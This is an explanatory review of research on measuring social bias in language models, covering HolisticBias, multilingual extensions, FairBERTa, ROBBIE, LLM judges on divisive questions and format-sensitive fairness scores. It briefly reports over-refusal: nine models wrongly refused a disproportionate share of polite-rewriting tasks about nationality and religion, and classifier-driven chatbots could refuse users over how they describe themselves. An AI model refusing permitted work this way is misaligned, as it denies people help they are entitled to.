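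The third measurement tests the classifiers that developers use to catch offensive text. Most HolisticBias sentences are harmless, so a classifier that flags "I am a [descriptor] parent" with one descriptor but not another is probably reacting to the descriptor itself. A chatbot that uses such a classifier might refuse to talk to people because of how they describe themselves.

Zhang and colleagues found similar differences in 2025 when they ran the sentences through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, whose scores varied by descriptor and by axis. They describe this as language models producing more harmful completions for some groups, but they scored the test sentences, not completions, so the result is evidence about the scorer.

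### What the chatbots did

Smith and colleagues applied Full Gen Bias to DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, and to a small and a large version of BlenderBot 2.0, Facebook's 2021 chatbot. All three are far behind the chatbots of 2026, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The paper takes its title from "I'm sorry to hear that," a reply to a speaker who had mentioned being disabled.

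DialoGPT scored 3.04, the small BlenderBot 7.46 and the large one 8.89. These scores don't show that DialoGPT was the fairest, because a chatbot that gives everyone the same bland answer will score low. One that uses what people tell it about themselves has more chances to respond differently.

*ROBBIE* (2023), a later study that reuses the descriptors, lists some of the original scores by axis. The large BlenderBot scored 7.47 on gender and sex, 5.78 on race and ethnicity, and 5.40 on religion. All three are below its overall score of 8.89, so much of the variation must have come from other axes or from differences between axes. A test limited to these three usual categories would have missed that variation, which is good evidence for covering many kinds of people.

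The team then tried to reduce the differences. They labelled each reply as biased or not, according to how strongly its style leaned towards the one typical for that descriptor. They trained the chatbot on the labelled replies and had it generate new ones with the "no bias" label. This lowered the large BlenderBot's score by 24%, to about 6.8, but expressions of envy and hate varied more between descriptors than before.

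Relying on a single bias score can mislead. The formula gives every style equal weight, so a fall in sympathy towards disabled people can outweigh a rise in hatred towards another group. These opposing changes were visible only because Smith and colleagues also reported groups of styles separately. Anyone using the score to approve a model would need that breakdown, and would probably also want to read the replies.

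Using a different bias test can also change which model looks more biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found this with ten tests and ten of the strongest recent models. Sun, Williams and Hupkes had found much the same for tests of compositional generalisation.

### Sentences that nobody says

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that template tests force models into exchanges unlike practical use. Few people, for example, open a conversation with "I am a disabled parent." Zhang and colleagues add that HolisticBias names the identity in an isolated sentence, so researchers may miss bias that depends on context or indirect cues. A name or neighbourhood can suggest someone's ethnicity without any descriptor.

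Templates are useful because they allow a controlled comparison. Real conversations with Deaf and hearing people differ in many ways, and a researcher could not tell which difference had changed a model's reply. Even the 2026 framework, which its makers present as a way to reconcile control with realism, used standardised templates for some of its results on countries. Using templates seems a reasonable compromise if researchers treat the results as preliminary and follow them up with more realistic tests.

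### Does bias in a model predict bias in use?

Researchers often distinguish intrinsic bias, which is in a model's internal representations, from extrinsic bias, which appears in the tasks people use the model for. If intrinsic bias reliably predicted extrinsic bias, a developer could test a model once and know roughly how it would behave in a hiring tool or a translation app. Smith and colleagues did not take a position on whether intrinsic bias reliably predicts extrinsic bias.

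The best-known evidence against it is a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), they compared the two kinds of measure across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation across settings. Cabello (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases, Fairness, and Applications of Language Models*, argues that the two need not agree even in principle. A model may associate groups with stereotypes, perform equally well for all groups, do both, or do neither. In her experiments, the two kinds of score were uncorrelated.

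But the older results may not apply to current models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the early studies mostly used static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Later studies of prompted models sometimes found a stronger link. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) adds that most earlier researchers had measured the two kinds of bias with different metrics, so a weak correlation might reflect only that mismatch. When the same metrics are used for both, bias in a pretrained model can carry over to tasks.

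Researchers also disagree about which tests belong on which side. Van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, treats differences in how a model scores text and in what it writes as behaviour. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* applies the term "intrinsic" to well-known tests that compare the likelihoods of sentences. Likelihood Bias could therefore fall on either side. Full Gen Bias measures what a chatbot writes, but replying sympathetically to a stranger is very different from making a decision about a loan.

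Van der Wal also explains why testing only the outputs isn't enough. Developers usually train a finished model further to behave well. This can suppress biased answers without removing the underlying associations, which an unusual prompt may bring out. But information about gender that researchers find inside a model may have no effect on its behavior. This evidence suggests that a large Likelihood Bias is a reason to test the application, and that the test is still worth running when the bias is small.

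### Moving beyond US English

Smith and colleagues wrote the list in US English and acknowledged that it was incomplete. They invited other people to add to and correct it, an approach partly inspired by Dynabench. According to later papers, the dataset has more than 600 descriptors and 472,000 sentences.

Other Meta researchers soon extended HolisticBias to more languages. For *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023) had linguists translate 325 whole sentences, made from 118 descriptors and three templates, into 50 languages. Translating the word lists and filling in the slots would not have worked, because in many languages the other words in the sentence have to change too. In Spanish, "I'm an alcoholic" is "Yo soy un alcohólico" if the speaker is a man and "Yo soy una alcohólica" if she is a woman. With separate versions for each grammatical gender, the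 dataset has 20,459 sentences.

They used these to test NLLB, Meta's translation model, in the 26 languages with enough masculine forms. They scored its output with spBLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale up to 100. Translations from English scored on average more than 8 points lower against the feminine version than against the masculine one, and 26.4 points lower in Arabic. The English sentences don't specify gender, so this shows that the model usually chose the masculine form, though it made "I'm a homemaker" feminine.

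The results for translation into English are more troubling. The model scored 3.8 points higher on masculine sentences than on feminine ones, even though both have the same correct English translation.

A year later, Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) found a way to use templates after all in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*. Linguists translated the templates and descriptors separately and labelled every slot with the gender and number it required. In Spanish, "deaf" has four forms (*sordo*, *sorda*, *sordos* and *sordas*), while "hard-of-hearing" has only one, *con sordera*. A program then combined the templates and descriptors that agreed in gender and number, producing about 6 million sentences in the first eight languages, including English. Translations again favoured masculine forms.

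The size of the dataset helps most with rare errors. Translation models occasionally insert an insult that was not in the original. Costa-jussà and colleagues report that when NLLB translated the full English HolisticBias, it did this in 0.004% of sentences in Chinese (20 examples) and 1.07% in Kinyarwanda (4,951 examples). An ordinary translation test has less than a two-hundredth as many sentences and might produce no examples in Chinese.

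### How other researchers have used the list

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report used only the descriptors. The developers counted how often each appeared in the model's training text and found that the text leaned towards the West. Among documents that mentioned any nationality on the list, 69.4% contained "American". "Christian" was the most common religious term.

In the gender counts, "he" and related pronouns appeared in many more documents than "she", but "female" appeared in more than "male", possibly because writers mention a person's sex more often when they think it is unusual in the context. The developers had to leave "white", "black" and "straight" out of their list of top terms because those words often have nothing to do with identity. Counts like these describe the training text and may be weak evidence about the model. *ROBBIE* found no strong relation between how unevenly the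 terms on an axis appeared in several training datasets and how biased chatbots were on that axis, although the chatbots were not trained on those datasets.

Zhang and colleagues praised the dataset's breadth in their audit but reported a "severe representational skew" in race and ethnicity. Only 18.6% of the relevant sentences are about White people, who make up 58.9% of the audit's US reference population. This mismatch is a weak criticism of a test that compares groups, since a researcher needs enough sentences about every group, however small. The measured skew also came mostly from the category "Other", which they assigned to 37.3% of the sentences and 2.1% of the population. On their scale, where 0 is a perfect match with the population, the skew is 0.93. Leaving out "Other" and rescaling the remaining shares lowers it to about 0.21, still about three times the 0.07 they found for religion.

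Researchers were still using HolisticBias in 2026, though often only in part. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) used the dataset's axes to sort hateful texts that nine models had been asked to rewrite politely. All nine wrongly refused a disproportionate share of the texts about nationality and religion. *RobustDebias* (2026) used some of the sentences as training data for reducing bias, which makes those sentences less useful for testing the same model afterwards. It measured the results only for gender, race and religion. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) compared only men with women and white people with Black people, and older datasets already covered both comparisons.

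## How Williams's later work assesses fairness

In the 2022 interview with Potts and Alic, Williams said that she thinks researchers should do something about social bias in the text that models learn from, but that some people think a model should simply reflect the world as it is. She hoped eventually to train models on synthetic data, or text that a program generates, because its makers would know exactly what it contained and be accountable for it. She didn't think this was workable yet, and said it might be futile.

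She was also cautious about scoring bias. When Potts said he was not sure he wanted a leaderboard for gender bias, she replied, "It seems tricky!" She strongly favoured preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned analyses in advance so that they cannot try several and report only the one that worked. But she thought people who study social bias in models would first have to agree on how to measure it.

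She had just used preregistration in a study with two psychologists. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, looked for androcentrism, the tendency to treat men as the typical people. They used static word embeddings, treating each word's list of numbers as a direction. Words with similar uses point in similar directions, and researchers measure the closeness by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are identical. In over 630 billion words of English, the words for people in general were closer to words for men than to words for women. The result held in three studies and three preregistered replications. (The interview transcript gives it the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

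Potts asked what anyone should do about this. Williams answered by describing a project, then unfinished, that rewrote the training text.

### Rewriting who a text is about

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), with Williams as last author, published that project a month later in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. Demographic perturbation means rewriting a text to change a person's demographic group while leaving the rest unchanged. Programs that swap words from a list often get this wrong. One turned "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" into "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek".

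The team therefore paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite texts by hand. The workers marked words that showed a person's gender, race or age, and rewrote each text for a new target group. This produced 98,583 pairs of texts, 70% of them about gender. The team then trained BART, an existing text-generating model, to imitate the workers. The resulting model can turn a passage about Queen Victoria into one about King Victor and change every "her" that refers to the queen. The team avoided changing words like "surgeon" and "pink", which have only a stereotyped link with gender, because they wanted to break that link.

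They also used the rewriter to measure fairness. Changing the name in "Sue's restaurant was to die for" from Sue to Yitong should not change whether a classifier labels the review positive. Their metric, the fairscore, is the percentage of texts whose predicted label changes after a rewrite, so lower is better.

To test whether training on rewritten text makes models fairer, the team trained FairBERTa, a model with the same design as RoBERTa, on a rewritten version of RoBERTa's training text. They trained separate models on the full 160 GB and on a 16 GB subset.

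| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| WEAT/SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
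| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Average on six GLUE tasks | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 84.7 |

The HolisticBias rows give a version of Likelihood Bias, as a percentage of descriptor pairs. WEAT and SEAT test for stereotyped associations between words or sentences, and the table gives the percentage of tests that found one. Lower is better for these three measures. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, so the ideal score is 50.

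FairBERTa did better on gender in every comparison and lost no accuracy on ordinary tasks. The results for race and age were mixed, perhaps because the rewriter had far fewer examples of them to learn from. With the full training text, FairBERTa scored as slightly fairer than RoBERTa on race on HolisticBias but less fair on CrowS-Pairs.

The team also tried "fairtuning", which rewrites only the examples used in a model's final training for a particular task. This lowered the fairscore by 0.84 points on average, and from 4.66% to 3.23% for the full-size RoBERTa. Average accuracy dropped slightly, by between 0.4 and 0.9 points. On RTE, a small inference dataset, the fairscore didn't improve in any of the four comparisons.

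Some of the improvement may come from the method itself. The same rewriter produced the training and test texts, so a fairtuned model had already trained on its style. In the published examples, the rewriter also corrects spelling and adds capital letters, and those edits might change a classifier's label.

Rewriting can change who an article is about, but it cannot fix a bias in which topics people chose to write about. Williams pointed this out in the interview, and Qian and colleagues acknowledged that their sources may mainly cover what interests educated people in Western countries. The method also weakens every association with a group, including harmless ones.

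The fairscore can also penalise correct classifications of hate speech. Under some definitions, only attacks on marginalised groups count as hateful, so the correct label can change when a text about women is rewritten to be about men. A classifier that changed its label accordingly would get a worse score. Qian and colleagues wrote that the measure is "based on equality, not equity", and warned readers not to conclude from names like FairBERTa that a model is fair.

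### Six measures and three remedies

*ROBBIE*, which Williams and nine colleagues published in 2023, compared six measures of bias and toxicity on five families of models: GPT-2, OPT, BlenderBot 3, BLOOM and the first LLaMa. For each measure, the model continues a set of opening phrases, and a classifier checks whether the continuations are toxic or disrespectful. Unlike HolisticBias, *ROBBIE* doesn't count harmless differences as bias.

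The team used several measures mainly to broaden coverage. The opening phrases come from different kinds of text, including Wikipedia, online comments and templates, and no single set covers all 12 demographic axes. HolisticBiasR, which puts the HolisticBias descriptors into an older set of templates called Regard, covers every axis except occupation. The team also worried that any fixed set of tests might come to define what counts as harm.

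A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. The smallest BlenderBot 3 wrote disrespectful continuations for 11.6% of the HolisticBiasR phrases, the lowest rate of any model tested, but for 34.6% of the original Regard phrases, among the highest. Both sets use the same templates and classifier, so the difference must come largely from which people the phrases mention.

To measure bias between groups, the team calculated a BiasScore for five of the six sets. They worked out how often a model's continuations were negative overall, then estimated a range of plausible rates for each group. The BiasScore is the percentage of groups whose range extends above the overall rate, and the stated ideal is zero.

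Under this rule, even a model that treated every group identically would have a BiasScore close to 100% with enough data, because the ranges for nearly all groups would extend a little above the overall rate. Smaller samples also tend to raise the score, because they give wider ranges. The published scores are therefore hard to read as amounts of bias. The overall score, an average weighted towards sets with many groups, also adds little to the HolisticBiasR score, since the two never differ by more than 1.6 points.

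The team tried three ways to make the models' text less harmful:

- Prompting puts an instruction before each opening phrase. A second model repeatedly revised the instruction, and the team kept the versions that worked best.
- Self-debiasing first encourages the model to write something toxic, then makes the words that this favours less likely in the real continuation.
- Adversarial triggering searches for a string of words that steers the model towards inoffensive text when placed at the start.

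Self-debiasing worked best on the largest GPT-2, where it reduced toxic and disrespectful text by 46% on average. Prompting worked best on the largest BlenderBot 3, with an average reduction of 28%, but it slightly increased GPT-2's toxicity. The team suggested that larger models adjust better to instructions. This is plausible, but the two models also had very different training data, so the comparison can't show whether size is the reason. The team did not try triggering on BlenderBot 3 because it required too much computing power.

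Self-debiasing appeared to make BlenderBot 3 much more biased, raising its BiasScore on HolisticBiasR from 79.2% to 94.8%. But the team tested this combination on only a tenth of the phrases to save time, which could explain part of the rise. Human raters found signs that both methods tried on BlenderBot 3 reduced its bias.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Developers increasingly use language models in place of people to judge other models' answers, and train new models on those judgements. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), again with Williams as last author, studied how such judges handle questions that divide people.

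The team collected about 900 questions, each with two defensible answers, from ten datasets. They include moral dilemmas, political controversies, unsolved scientific questions and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where a dataset recorded votes, the team generally kept only questions on which neither answer got more than 70%.

As answerers, five models could choose either side or remain neutral. As judges, they read two short arguments, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. A pairwise judge saw both arguments together and picked the better one or declared a tie. A pointwise judge scored each argument separately, and equal scores counted as neutral. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie. The table shows how often each model was neutral, averaged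 over the ten datasets.

| Model | Answerer (%) | Pairwise judge (%) | Pointwise judge (%) | Debate judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 6 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 11 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 0 | 38 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 13 | 33 | 38 |

Radharapu and colleagues concluded that balanced answers may be only a "facade of neutrality". The drop for pairwise judges is very large and appears in all five models. The two Llama models almost never declared a tie, although the instructions allowed it.

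The rest of the contrast depends on whether the team offered the answerers a neutral option. On nine of the datasets, GPT-4o stayed neutral 71% of the time when it had that option, but only 38% when it didn't. On the same datasets, it was neutral in 32% of cases both as a pointwise judge and as a debate judge. So GPT-4o took sides nearly as often when it answered questions without a neutral option as it did in those two roles.

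A judge may also prefer an argument because it seems better written. In a side experiment, the team gave GPT-4o a simpler instruction and had it compare one-word answers with no arguments. GPT-4o then declared a tie at least 96% of the time on five of the nine datasets. Its choices on those questions seem to have depended more on the arguments than on a fixed opinion.

The judge's reason may not matter much for training, because a developer who trains a model on pairwise verdicts will teach it to favour one side of a divisive question whether the judge liked the conclusion or the prose. The team did not train a model this way, so the study doesn't show how large the effect would be. Allowing ties would not have helped with the Llama judges, so it is probably safer to leave such questions out or have people judge them. Radharapu and colleagues also noted that neutrality isn't always desirable.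 Laws on alcohol differ between countries, for example, and a developer may want a model to give the local rule.

Williams had objected earlier to models that issue moral verdicts, in a 2022 critique with Zeerak Talat and four other researchers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), apparently an earlier version, examines Delphi, a model trained partly on data from online forums to judge everyday situations. The critique argues that Delphi is an inconsistent normative model, one that tells people what is right, although its makers had presented it as a descriptive model that reports what people think is right. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) attributes a similar complaint to Talat and colleagues, that such training mixes conflicting values without stating them. The 2021 version also warns researchers not to assume a future in which technology must depend on automated moral judgements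 made without human involvement.

### Scores that change with the format

In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Tang, Truong and colleagues raise a more recent objection, which applies to fairness tests in general. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same fairness questions in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how the answer options were marked, for example with letters, numbers or bullets, and in whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons.

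They used two benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people, and Difference-Awareness tests whether it treats groups differently when there is good reason to. They ran each of 22 formats five times and calculated how much of the variation in a model's score came from the format rather than from random differences between runs. The median share was 55% and 61% for the two BBQ scores, and 90% and 85% for the two Difference-Awareness scores. With this many formats and runs, chance alone would produce about 19%, so the format does affect scores.

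However, these percentages don't compare the effect of format with the differences between models. If a model gives almost the same answers on every run, even a tiny effect of format will account for most of the variation. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 57-fold difference between two BBQ scores for GLM 4.7 Flash, also sounds larger than it is. The scores were 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the ratio is huge because the second score is so close to zero.

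The changes in ranking are more worrying. In the four examples Tang and colleagues plotted, models often moved between the top and the bottom depending on the format. Shuffling the answers in MMLU had barely changed the order of models. Fairness rankings may be less stable because many models score close to zero, so a small change in score can move one past several others.

Using several measures helps researchers cover more groups and kinds of text, but it does not solve this problem. Each score can still shift with the format, and an average will hide the shifts. Tang and colleagues make the same objection to suites of benchmarks. Their experiment used multiple-choice questions, so it does not apply directly to *ROBBIE*, where models continue a text. But *ROBBIE* contains a similar warning. When the team changed only the settings that control how randomly LLaMa picks its words, LLaMa's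 BiasScore on HolisticBiasR rose from 66.8% to 77.1%. The team had also used different settings for different model families, which makes the families hard to compare.

Tang and colleagues propose watching how models behave in conversation instead. Two copies of a model discuss a test question, one assigned an identity such as a Black physician, and the researchers count how often each copy adopts the other's answer. Across 8 million conversations, they found patterns that were specific to each model and held across benchmarks. That consistency is an advantage over the question scores, though how readily a model changes its answer in a discussion is only one way it could treat people unequally.

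Anyone who still uses the older tests could run each one in many formats and publish the full range of scores. Otherwise, a developer could choose among 22 formats and report only the score that makes its model look fairest. Preregistering the format, in line with the practice Williams favoured in 2022, would prevent this, but it would not show which format gives the right answer.
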